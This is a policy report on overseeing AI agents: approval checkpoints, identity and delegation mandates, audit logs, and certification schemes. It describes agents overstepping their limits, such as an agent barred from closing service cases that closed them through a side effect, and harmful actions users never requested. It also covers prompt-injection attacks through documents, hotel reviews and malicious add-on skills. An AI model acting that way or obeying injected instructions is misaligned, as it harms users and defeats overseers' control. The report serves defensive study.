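The Government of Canada organises its advice to federal employees around two principles, bounded autonomy and recoverability. Bounded autonomy means tight, explicit limits on an agent's data, tools, permissions and scope. Users should see a label such as "draft only" and a short, plain-language list of what the agent can and cannot do. Where possible, the agent should start with permission only to view and draft, and get permission to send, update or publish only for steps that require it.

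Recoverability means that staff can pause or stop the agent and quickly restore a safe state. They need an off switch outside the agent, and a full record of its actions in a system that the agent cannot alter. The Government of Canada wants departments to design on the assumption that somebody will eventually compromise an agent, one of its tools or its credentials. If staff can't fully undo an action, they should be able to preview and refuse it, and legal reviewers should identify cases where using an agent would be inappropriate.

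Every agent also has a named human owner, who remains accountable even when the agent acts within its approved permissions. If the owner changes jobs, the department must pause the agent, switch it off or explicitly transfer responsibility. Otherwise the agent could keep acting for a department where nobody knows its purpose any more.

Canada is stricter than Singapore on approvals. Singapore's IMDA lets an organisation decide which checkpoints are significant. Canada expects its officials to include a confirmation step whenever an agent sends, publishes, approves, spends or updates records, unless the likely impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially easy to reverse.

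Two case studies in the guide show how the principles work together. In one, an agent drafts replies to the public and routes their cases. During a surge in requests, it starts closing cases because certain actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a case as resolved, and some people get incomplete service. In the well-governed version, the agent has no permission to send final replies or change a case's status, and it pauses and alerts staff if it triggers a closure. Some cases still get closed, but employees see the closures in the log, stop the agent and reopen the cases with a procedure they have already tested.

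The other case concerns a document-scanning agent that exposes sensitive information after a prompt injection. The careful department tests its agent with misleading text beforehand. The agent reads only approved sources, after other software has removed links and scripts, and it can do little more than add a tag, raise an alert or send a document for review. Sharing outside the department is off by default. When the agent behaves oddly, staff pause it before it shares anything.

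Both stories lack a named department and figures, and they serve as illustrations rather than evidence. The first is still useful because it shows a limit on an agent failing. Officials had barred the agent from closing cases, but it closed them through a side effect of another system. The public was protected because the closures could be noticed and reversed, and a department that had adopted only bounded autonomy would have lacked that protection.

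### When the deployer is a government

Someone applying for a disability benefit or a work permit usually has only one government to apply to, whereas a customer who dislikes an airline's agent can book with another airline. If the government wrongly refuses her, she may lose months of income or the right to stay in the country. She is also entitled to a fair process and, in many cases, reasons for the decision. To give her those reasons, an official must be able to explain what an agent did with her file.

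Since 2019, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions about people, or to produce assessments used in those decisions. Before using a system, a department must rate its likely impact from level I (brief and reversible) to level IV (lasting and irreversible). At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. Departments must also tell people about the automation, explain the results and give them a way to challenge a decision.

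The Government of Canada tells employees to find out whether the Directive applies before they use an agent. It generally holds that agents should do narrow internal tasks and that public servants should make the final decisions. An agent might check that an application is complete, collect the relevant files and send borderline cases to an official.

Even that modest job can affect the outcome. If the agent marks an application as incomplete and nobody opens it, the agent has in effect refused the application, which it was not supposed to have the power to do. The Government of Canada warns of a related danger it calls "automation drift", in which staff under pressure gradually start treating an agent's rankings or summaries as decisions. It recommends that experts occasionally do the agent's work by hand and compare the results. It also wants departments to plan, before launch, how much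 oversight an agent will need and who will have time to provide it. This advice is sensible, but following it reduces the savings that make agents attractive to a busy office.

Governments can also limit risk by giving agents to their own staff first. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for low-risk systems and without external tools. According to Rajah & Tann, GovTech used that period to build central logging and monitoring, test its defences against attacks, and find ways to make approvals less tiring for the people giving them.

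### What people do when an agent asks permission

GovTech had reason to worry about approval fatigue, which sets in when people confirm so many requests that they stop reading them. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes automation bias as trusting an automated system too much because it has been reliable so far. The two can reinforce each other. When an agent is usually right, its supervisor has less reason to look closely and is less prepared for the times it is wrong.

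The most detailed usage data come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

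Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as people moving from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That seems plausible, and it is how a manager treats a competent employee. But most interruptions don't seem to be attempts to prevent harm. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who haven't approved actions in advance also have less need to interrupt, since they can refuse at the next prompt.

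Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The figure fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see any checks its customers carried out elsewhere.

A person overseeing an agent may not be paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task with the agent. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

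Anthropic ran the same commands through a separate classifier that automatically reviews each action before the agent carries it out. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught six of the commands it let through. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so adding the testers would have improved on the classifier alone by about half a percentage point.

The testers may have been unusually careless because they were working in a test environment, with none of their own projects or files at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change that reduces the number of prompts, which took effect for new sessions on its individual and small-team plans in August. Still, carelessness would need to have had a very large effect to explain a refusal rate as low as 13.6%, and behaviour outside the experiment also suggests that users review requests poorly. Users approve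 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, though this is weak evidence because most requests are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them too. The stronger evidence is that 62% of users have at some point either bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

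Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that the automatic check still misses 11% of dangerous commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, and gives the example of an apparently routine setup instruction that installs a malicious program. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, an approach close to Canada's bounded autonomy.

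### Fewer approvals, in better places

IMDA had already conceded in January that people can't continuously oversee every agent when there are many. Supporters of the approach can therefore accept the evidence on fatigue and still defend human approval, provided organisations reserve it for high-stakes or irreversible actions and rely on technical limits for the rest.

This could remove most prompts, since only 0.8% of the nearly one million actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. But nearly half the sample was software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. A shopping agent would probably take irreversible actions more often. Reversibility is also hard to judge one action at a time. Reading a medical record or searching the web changes nothing by itself, but an agent that puts details from the record into a search has permanently disclosed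 them.

Asking less often won't be enough either, since Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The kind of question also seems to matter, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject a plan because they prefer another method rather than because they have spotted a danger, but they have at least read it. IMDA advises keeping requests short and clear, and letting people edit a complicated plan instead of only accepting or refusing it. The traveller may do better than the testers, because she knows when she wants to fly and how much a refund matters to her, whereas a programmer may not know what an obscure command does.

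The table applies the two governments' criteria to the Toronto booking. The governments wrote these criteria for organisations, but a company that runs a consumer agent could use them as its defaults.

| Step | Does it need the traveller's approval? | Technical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Search for fares and read their conditions | No, because it changes nothing | Read-only access to travel sites |
| Open an account on an unfamiliar site and accept its terms | Yes, because it is unusual and may bind her to a contract | A list of permitted sites |
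| Enter passport and card details | Yes, or she types them in herself | The agent has no access to the details until she agrees |
| Pay for the ticket | Yes, because she may not get the money back | The card refuses charges above 1,500 Canadian dollars |
| Add the flight to her calendar | No, because she can delete the entry | Access to one calendar only |
| Email the itinerary to her companion | Yes, because she can't unsend it | The agent can write only to addresses she has chosen |
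| Replace the ticket if the price falls | Yes, because it cancels one purchase and makes another | No power to cancel bookings |

If the agent stays on sites she already uses, it could put the passport details, payment and itinerary on one screen, so she would have to approve only once. She might also exempt refundable fares below 1,000 dollars from approval, which IMDA would permit because it lets users define checkpoints.

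The limits and the approval would catch different mistakes. A card limit in Canadian dollars would have blocked the earlier payment of 1,480 US dollars even if she wasn't paying attention. No spending limit can detect that "refundable" meant a voucher, so the approval screen would have to state plainly that the airline gives refunds as credit, not cash.

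## The view that every agent needs a provable identity and mandate

The spending limit and the approval screen work on the traveller's side of the booking. The airline still receives only a login and a card number, so it can't tell what she permitted. Supporters of provable identity want every agent to carry evidence that a stranger can check, showing which agent it is, whom it acts for and what its mandate allows. The airline could then refuse a booking that broke her conditions, before she lost any money.

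### Why training the agent is not enough

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the general argument in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Much AI research tries to improve the agent itself, for example by training it to follow instructions or resist prompt injection. Chan and colleagues compare this to driver training. Good drivers make roads safer, but a city also needs traffic lights and speed cameras, because people share the road with strangers whose driving they know nothing about. Similarly, an airline can't tell whether an agent that visits its website for someone has been trained to be reliable.

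Chan and colleagues use the term "agent infrastructure" for technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that affect how those agents deal with the world. They want this infrastructure to attribute actions, shape interactions, and detect and remedy harm.

Attribution means tracing an action to an agent and then to a legally responsible person or organisation. If an agent phoned people and tricked them into giving up their bank details, investigators could find whoever controlled it if the phone network tagged each call with that person's identity, much as they find a driver from a licence plate. The people called would not need to see the name, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when the law required. Who should have that access is a separate dispute, which also concerns China's national identity system for agents.

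A travel site could shape interactions by giving agents an interface separate from the pages people use. If a malicious message began spreading between agents, the site could shut down that interface while people kept booking.

Remedies include ways to report incidents and to reverse an agent's actions. For example, two people might let their agents trade on the condition that the marketplace cancels the sale if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other.

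This is a research agenda that rests more on analogy than on tests. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can steal identifiers, that sellers may resist reversals that make demand hard to predict, and that users who can easily undo a purchase have less reason to watch their agents. But the argument for attribution is strong even if the rest proves impractical, because a site that can't tell agents apart can't report or block the one that caused harm.

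### From a password to a mandate

Many agents, including Dots, can use saved passwords to log in to accounts as their users. An agent with the traveller's airline password could book her flight, but it could also spend her points, cancel her other trips or change the email address on the account. The password works until she changes it, and the airline's records will look as if she did everything herself.

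*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources, cites an estimate that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are in effect passwords for programs. If five agents share a key and one of them deletes a database, nobody can tell from the key which one did it.

A better method has existed for years. OAuth is a standard that lets one service use part of a person's account at another without learning her password, as when an online calendar reads her itinerary from an airline. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend OAuth and a related sign-in standard, OpenID Connect, to agents. A service could then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the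 action. For the flight, the process would go like this:

1. The traveller signs in to an identity provider, such as the company whose account she uses to log in to other sites. The provider issues an ID token, a signed digital statement of who she is.
2. She registers the agent with the provider, or the agent's developer does this automatically when she sets it up. The agent gets its own credential, which identifies it and can also describe its abilities and limitations.
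3. She grants a mandate by signing a delegation token. This refers to the other two tokens and states what the agent may do and when the permission ends.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the airline. The airline checks that the signatures are genuine, that the tokens belong together, that the mandate is still in force, and that the booking falls within it.
5. The airline makes or refuses the booking, and its log names both the traveller and the agent.
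6. The mandate expires, or the traveller revokes it. The airline then refuses any further request.

The fourth step depends on digital signatures. The traveller's device holds a secret key and shares a matching public key. It uses the secret key to compute a signature from the exact text of the mandate, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. If the agent changed 1,500 dollars to 15,000 in the mandate, the check would fail.

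A signature doesn't prevent a token from being stolen, however, and many tokens work for anybody who holds a copy. Otsuka and colleagues describe a stricter kind that requires the agent to also sign every request with its own key. Each request's signature covers details such as the web address and the time, so a thief who copies the token but not the key can't use it.

The OpenID Foundation (2025), an industry body that develops sign-in standards, recommends a similar approach in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. Tobin South was the lead author of both papers, so their agreement is not independent support. But the second paper adds a useful way to handle decisions that a mandate doesn't cover. If the agent needs permission for something new two days after the traveller's request, it can contact the identity provider, which sends a prompt to her phone. She can approve or refuse without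 having the airline's website open, and the agent can continue with other work while it waits.

### A mandate for the Toronto flight

The traveller's request for a refundable return flight to Singapore for at most 1,500 dollars might become the following mandate.

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| User | The traveller, as her identity provider knows her | Shows whose authority the agent is using |
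| Agent | The copy of the booking agent that is working for her, and the company that provides it | Stops other programs from using the mandate |
| Purpose | One return ticket from Toronto to Singapore in her name, leaving on 6 February 2027 and returning on 20 February | Rules out other trips and passengers |
| Spending cap | 1,500 Canadian dollars, including taxes and fees | Limits the loss and settles the currency |
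| Fare condition | Fully refundable to the original card, with no vouchers | Defines "refundable" |
| Purchases | One | Prevents duplicate bookings |
| Expiry | Friday at midnight, Toronto time | Ends the permission if she forgets about it |

The agent field is hard to fill in. Thousands of customers may use the same model with the same standing instructions, so neither identifies the agent working for her. Chan and colleagues therefore attach identifiers to an "agent instance", meaning the model and its supporting software running for a particular user, with the instance's own history, memory and tools.

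Few people would write such a table to buy a ticket. South and colleagues suggest that a language model should turn the user's plain request into structured rules, which the user then corrects and approves. Ordinary software enforces the approved rules, so a later prompt injection can't make the agent exceed the cap. But the model can make mistakes in the translation, and South and colleagues accept that users may miss subtle ones. The evidence on approval fatigue gives good reason to worry about this, though a traveller might still read seven short fields more carefully than her fortieth permission request of the day.

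South and colleagues also find limits on resources much easier to write than limits on tasks. Resources such as cards, folders and websites are distinct items, so a rule can list the ones an agent may use. Tasks are more open-ended. "Spend at most 1,500 dollars" is easy to enforce, but an airline's computer could not apply "find me a sensible flight" as a rule. They therefore recommend strict limits on resources as the foundation, with instructions in ordinary language added as guidance.

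### What a verifier can catch

The verifier is whoever checks the mandate, which here could be the airline or the traveller's card issuer. The table shows how the verifier would handle eight possible failures.

| What goes wrong | Can the verifier catch it? |
|---|---|
| The ticket costs 1,480 US dollars | Yes, because the cap is in Canadian dollars |
| The agent tries to pay on Saturday | Yes, because the mandate has expired |
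| A thief's program presents a stolen copy of the mandate | Yes, if the agent has to prove that it holds its own key |
| The agent buys a second ticket from another airline | Only if both airlines consult a shared record, or the card issuer keeps count |
| The airline gives refunds only as vouchers | Only if its fare data correctly states how it gives refunds |
| The agent picks a 40-hour journey when a shorter one costs less | No, because both are within the limits |
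| A hidden instruction in a hotel review steers the agent to a dearer fare that she would still have allowed | No, for the same reason |
| The mandate has the wrong return date and she signs it anyway | No, because the verifier sees only what she signed |

A card limit would also have blocked the US-dollar price, but only the mandate gives the verifier a chance to catch the voucher. The mandate doesn't prevent the agent from making poor choices within its limits. A tighter one could rule out journeys over 24 hours, but each new condition creates more work for the traveller and makes the agent more likely to find no ticket.

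Otsuka and colleagues argue more broadly that current methods check the "container" of an agent's identity, such as a token or certificate, and not the model, the instructions or the intention behind the next action. An agent can pass every check and then follow an attacker's instructions. They describe one proposal that ties the identity to a digital fingerprint of the model and its software version, so that any change to the model would invalidate the credential. This would expose a substituted model but would not prevent the original model from making a bad choice.

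Mandates also work best when the agent has only one principal. The OpenID Foundation gives the example of a chief financial officer who sets up an agent to answer questions in a company chat channel. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, so it may reveal salaries to colleagues who have no right to see them. The agent's permission is valid, but it does not limit the answers to what everyone in the channel is allowed to see.

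A mandate could still change who bears a loss. An airline that had received a mandate for refundable fares only would struggle to defend selling a non-refundable one on the grounds that the agent had apparent authority. South and colleagues also point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted. Under the Act, if two parties agree on a security procedure and one of them skips it, the other may be able to avoid the consequences of an error the procedure would have caught. An American customer might use this rule against an airline that had agreed to check mandates and failed to.

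The same evidence can count against the user. If a traveller signed a mandate for any refundable fare under 1,500 dollars, she would find it harder to disown the 40-hour journey her agent booked than if she had given it only a vague instruction.

### When an agent delegates to another agent

Suppose the traveller's agent passes the fare search to a specialist agent, which asks a third agent to check one airline's prices. The airline has never heard of the traveller's agent and must decide whether the request traces back to a real person's permission.

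The usual principle, which engineers call scope attenuation, is that authority should shrink, or at least not grow, at each step. If P₁ is the set of actions the traveller permits her own agent, P₂ the set her agent passes to the specialist, and P₃ the set the specialist passes on, then P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁. For example, her agent may search and buy. It lets the specialist search and reserve a fare but not pay, and the specialist lets the third agent only read prices. An attacker who takes over the third agent can then do little more than read prices.

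*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the sign-in standard, would require any service using it to verify the whole chain of delegation and confirm that no agent had passed on more authority than it held. The proposal also recommends time limits and lets services cap the length of a chain.

Otsuka and colleagues find two obstacles. No widely deployed token carries a verifiable record of the whole chain, and services have no common vocabulary for permissions. If one company calls a permission "manage trips" and another calls one "create booking", software can't determine whether the second is narrower than the first. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent should translate its instructions into precise terms and send them back for approval. In their example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data, and the accounting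 agent replies that it interprets this as read-only access to two columns of a particular dataset. The user or the first agent can then confirm or correct that interpretation, and a copy goes in the log.

Spending caps need an extra rule. If the traveller sets a cap of 1,500 dollars and her agent gives that same cap to two booking agents, neither has more authority than she granted, but together they can spend 3,000. Her agent has to divide the cap into shares that total no more than 1,500, or one party, such as the card issuer, has to track the combined spending.

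Revocation is harder still. Suppose she cancels the trip on Wednesday afternoon while several agents are still working on it. The OpenID Foundation describes two ways of passing on authority, which differ in how easily she can withdraw it:

- Each agent asks a central server for a narrower token to give to the next agent. The server knows which tokens it has issued and can cancel them, but every handover takes longer.
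- An agent creates the narrower token itself, without contacting anybody. This is faster and works across organisations, but there may be no complete list of the tokens that agents have created, so her cancellation may not reach them all.

The OpenID Foundation calls revocation "largely unsolved" in such systems. Its Shared Signals Framework lets an identity provider notify other services of a cancellation almost immediately, but only services that have adopted the framework receive the notice. Short expiry times give limited protection because agents can send many requests before a token expires. An agent that sends ten requests a minute can send up to 600 more if its token stays valid for an hour after the cancellation. The OpenID Foundation therefore suggests limiting the number of times an agent can use a credential. The traveller's mandate does this by allowing only one purchase, so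 a late cancellation can leave her with at most one unwanted ticket, as long as someone tracks how many purchases the agent has made.

The OpenID Foundation also distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's current access, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity and permissions from every system. If an attacker has taken over an agent, revocation alone may leave behind a registration that the attacker can reuse. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency tries to limit the problem at its source with guidance that, according to Otsuka and colleagues, forbids agents to pass privileges to one another without explicit authorisation.

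### Logs and payment mandates as evidence

If the traveller and the airline disagree about the ticket, each needs to show what she authorised and what the agent did. When the agent uses her password, the log records only her name. Delegation instead gives the agent a token with separate fields for her and the agent, so the log can record both. She could then show that the agent made the purchase, and the airline could show that she had given it permission.

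Such a record is useful only if it is complete and nobody has altered it. Otsuka and colleagues find that records can be incomplete under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a popular standard for connecting agents to tools. Each tool may keep its own log, and a tool call contains no verifiable reference to the consent that justified it. An investigator might find a fare search in one log, a payment in another and nothing to connect either to the traveller's request.

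A common way to expose alterations to a log is to store a fingerprint of the previous entry in each new one. If somebody changes the third entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the fourth. The company that keeps the log could still rewrite that entry and every one after it, so an outside party should hold a copy of the latest fingerprint. This matters for consumer agents because the provider that keeps the log may be the company the user wants to sue.

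US agencies have started to treat agents' records as evidence. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists collecting, retaining and analysing evidence among ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents exceed their instructions. The advice is mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them.

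Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the user's consent to a purchase as signed evidence. As the OpenID Foundation describes it, the traveller first signs an Intent Mandate containing her instructions, then signs a Cart Mandate to approve the particular ticket the agent finds. If she has authorised the purchase in advance, the agent can produce the Cart Mandate for her, but only if the ticket exactly meets the Intent Mandate's conditions.

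The first version gives her the better evidence. If she signed a cart that described the fare as refundable, it would show what she had relied on, which Jake Moffatt had to prove against Air Canada. If the agent produced the cart, she can still show that the ticket didn't match her signed intent. That partly corrects an oddity of existing law, under which her claim weakens as the agent does more without her. But if her Intent Mandate only says "a refundable flight", the two sides can still argue about whether a voucher counts as a refund.

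The OpenID Foundation also describes KYAPay, a protocol that lets an agent buy from a service where its user has no account. It combines verified identity and payment details in one token, so the agent can register and pay in a single step. This would be convenient for the Toronto booking if the cheapest fare were on an unfamiliar site. It would also remove a pause in which the traveller might have asked whether she wanted to deal with that site.

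### Where the standards stand

A service can already use mature standards to check one agent acting for one user, at least within a single organisation. Otsuka and colleagues report that Block, a payments company, uses a full set of identity standards for its agents in production. They found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a longer chain trace authority back to the person who first granted it.

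Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, are among those trying to fill the gaps. A draft submitted there, known as AIMS, combines existing standards so that an agent's credential also identifies its owner. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the draft in April 2026, it was an individual submission, and its security considerations section still read "TODO Security".

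In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, a programme of work rather than a standard, in February 2026. The aims NIST lists include leadership in international standards bodies, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity.

The most relevant document, a concept paper titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project to show how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents. It also asks the public how to handle delegation, revoke an agent's keys and make logs tamper-proof. These are the hard questions for the mandate view, and NIST was still seeking answers to them in February. The initial project would cover only agents inside businesses and agencies, where the organisation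 can control both the agents and the systems they use. The paper leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, and an airline would see the traveller's agent as one of these.

In March, the OpenID Foundation (2026) answered a separate NIST request for information about the security of AI agents, describing a mismatch between what users and agents expect and what developers have built. Comments on the concept paper closed on 2 April, and NIST staff have since published two blog posts, neither of which is a standard. The first, Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026), draws on the public comments and describes many of the problems as ones that have troubled identity management for decades. The second, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), appeared on 27 October. In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens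 from misuse, which would help agents but apply to online services generally.

Companies that don't want to wait can turn to industry guidance. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) uses the example of an agent that processes invoices to show how a company would delegate authority to it, log its actions and revoke its access.

| Work | What it is for | Stage |
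|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Giving an app or agent limited access to an account | In use |
| SPIFFE | Proving which program is running, mainly within one organisation | In use |
| MCP with OAuth 2.1 | Controlling an agent's access to tools | MCP is in use; OAuth 2.1 was still a draft in February 2026 |
| AIMS | Identifying agents and their owners | Early IETF draft as of April 2026 |
| Web Bot Auth | Letting an agent's provider sign its requests to websites | IETF proposal, with support from Cloudflare and Vercel in 2025 |
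| OIDC-A 1.0 | Verifying chains of delegation | Proposal |
| AP2 | Recording consent to a purchase | Protocol that Google introduced in 2025 |
| NIST concept paper | Applying identity standards to agents inside organisations | Draft; comments closed in April 2026 |
| NIST token guidelines | Protecting access tokens of all kinds | Final since September 2026 |

Web Bot Auth addresses a weakness that the other schemes share. An agent that clicks through ordinary web pages bypasses the systems that would check a mandate, and the OpenID Foundation considers it nearly impossible to tell such an agent from its user. With Web Bot Auth, the agent's provider would sign each request, so the airline would know which company's agent sent it, but not that the traveller had set a 1,500-dollar cap. Even a site operator that can check both identity and mandate may refuse to deal with agents.

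Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that it might be urgent to move agents into separate channels. At the time, agents struggled with websites designed for people, which gave developers a reason to prefer a simpler channel. That reason has weakened now that Dots can use those websites. Airlines might want mandates to settle arguments about who ordered what, but they have little reason to check mandates until many agents carry them, and developers have little reason to issue them until airlines check. A provider can add a spending limit or an approval screen without waiting for anyone else.

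## The view that independent bodies should vouch for agents

A mandate shows an airline what the traveller permitted, but it doesn't help her judge whether the agent is any good. She can't test the agent on a thousand flights before trusting it with her card, and its code would reveal little about what the language model will do. Riley would leave that judgement to accountable institutions that check agents and the companies behind them, as a form of trust infrastructure.

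Riley's main example is OpenClaw, which people extend with downloadable add-ons called "skills". He cites researchers who found that 12% to 20% of the skills in OpenClaw's repository and others like it were malicious, not just insecure. Someone who installed five at random would have a 47% to 67% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. People don't choose at random, and popular skills are probably safer, but one malicious skill is enough to do harm if the agent can read its user's email and spend her money.

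Repositories can filter out harmful skills, but Riley is certain that no filter will catch them all. If a repository holds 1,500 malicious skills, a filter that catches 95% still lets 75 through. He would therefore admit only skills that somebody has approved. A harmful skill that nobody has noticed would then stay out unless a reviewer approved it by mistake.

Riley argues in the Data Transfer Initiative's *What–or whom–do you trust?* that some technical substitutes for vouching are insufficient. Open-source code helps experts see how software handles data, but doesn't guarantee that it handles the data well. A sealed-off environment makes untrusted software safer to run, but many useful tasks, such as the flight booking, need the internet and personal data. He concludes that reviewers should usually vouch for the legal entity behind the agent. A reviewer identifies the company, examines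 its policies and practices, and then monitors whether it follows them.

This makes sense for Muse or Dots, since the company remains when the model changes. It fits OpenClaw less well, because someone who runs it on her own laptop may herself be the responsible entity, and she learns nothing from a register that confirms her name. She needs somebody to check the skills the agent uses and the people who wrote them.

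### Five kinds of institution

| Institution | How it produces trust | What it could do about the Toronto booking |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Checks who a provider is and how it handles data, then lists it publicly | Let the airline confirm that a real company with a reviewed privacy policy is behind the agent |
| Certifier | Tests a product or organisation against a standard | Test whether the agent can tell a refund from a voucher |
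| Auditor | Examines records of what a company did | Check whether the agent really asked for approval before payments |
| Insurer | Prices the risk, sets conditions and pays for covered losses | Charge the provider more if its agent keeps buying the wrong fares |
| Incident-reporting body | Collects failures from many companies and spreads the lessons | Notice that several agents misread the same airline's fare page |

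Incident reporting seems to be the least developed of these for agents. Riley notes that Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report certain incidents involving high-risk AI, but that the framework largely does not cover agents. A wasted fare is also too small to prompt an investigation. The traveller would complain to her provider, which has little reason to warn its competitors.

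### The Data Trust Registry

Riley's organisation, the Data Transfer Initiative, built its registry to address a problem that predates agents. Each platform that holds personal data has its own procedure for vetting the companies that ask for it. *Announcing DTI's Data Trust Registry* (2025) gives the example of a startup for sharing wedding photos, which could spend a couple of years getting through separate reviews at Google, Amazon and other photo services. The registry replaces these with one review that every platform can use.

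People with experience in security and compliance assess the applications. For Trust Level 1, which is for non-sensitive data, they check the organisation's details, the identity of the service, its privacy policy and whether it communicates securely. Level 2 is for more sensitive data and adds, among other things, stronger authentication and a security audit by an outside firm.

By April 2026, well over ten companies had joined, according to *DTI's Data Trust Registry is now post-pilot* (2026). Meta, a founding member of the Data Transfer Initiative, was using the results to decide which companies could connect to its data-transfer systems. In June, *Launching the DTI Badge of Accreditation* (2026) announced a badge for every listed service. It compares the badge to the dolphin logo on a can of tuna, because users can't see how a company protects their data, just as shoppers can't see how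 the fish was caught. Companies choose where to display the badge but must link it to their registry entry. Helmit, a German child-safety app at Level 2, shows it on its website.

The badge is weak evidence of what an agent will do. Neither level tests whether an agent follows instructions, resists prompt injection or buys the right fare, so a Level 2 company could sell an agent that mistakes vouchers for refunds. At Level 1, the company doesn't even need an outside security audit. Riley presents the registry as a starting point for agents. It is a reasonable one for personal data, but the traveller is also trusting the agent with her money.

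### A certificate for the agent itself

AIUC-1 comes closer to what she needs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched this certification for AI agents in 2025. Limebear describes it in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, written for ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice agents and holds the certificate. The standard has 51 requirements on matters such as data leaks, unauthorised actions, false answers and the logging of what agents do. The requirements are broken down into 130 controls. Of these, 65 are mandatory, and the rest apply depending on what the agent does.

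Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first compares the company's safeguards with the standard, and the company fixes what is missing. AIUC then attacks the working system with prompt injections and other tricks. An auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether to issue the certificate. The certificate lasts 12 months, with new technical tests every quarter.

ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The company doesn't say how many they failed. Even if they failed none, a common statistical rule (three divided by the number of tests) would only put the true failure rate below about 1 in 1,945, with 95% confidence. That figure also assumes the tests are a random sample of the situations agents face in use. AIUC models its tests on known incidents, which is a sensible way to look for weaknesses but doesn't measure how often an ordinary customer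 will have trouble.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools and data. The vendor also picks the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser is most concerned that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. He compares this with the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

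AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit their own insurance business, so they have a reason to be strict. That is a good answer to the extent that AIUC bears those losses itself. But its chief executive, Rune Kvist, also says that "leading insurers" offer the cover, and the more of the risk they carry, the weaker AIUC's incentive. Other roles overlap as well. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says it acts only as an assessor, but that AIUC's team helps companies fix their gaps before testing them. ElevenLabs helps shape the requirements for voice agents, which its own products then have to meet.

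The scheme is spreading anyway. BSI now offers it too (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). Since June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body that contributes to the standard, has let certified companies show the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry. Zeltser advises buyers to treat a report as useful evidence, and to ask which agent, tools and model versions it covered and what the latest quarterly test found.

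### Insurance for what agents do

Kvist compares certification to airbags, which earn a driver cheaper insurance. A certified agent could likewise get better insurance terms. Fortune (2025) describes insurance as Kvist's way of rewarding safer products without waiting for regulation.

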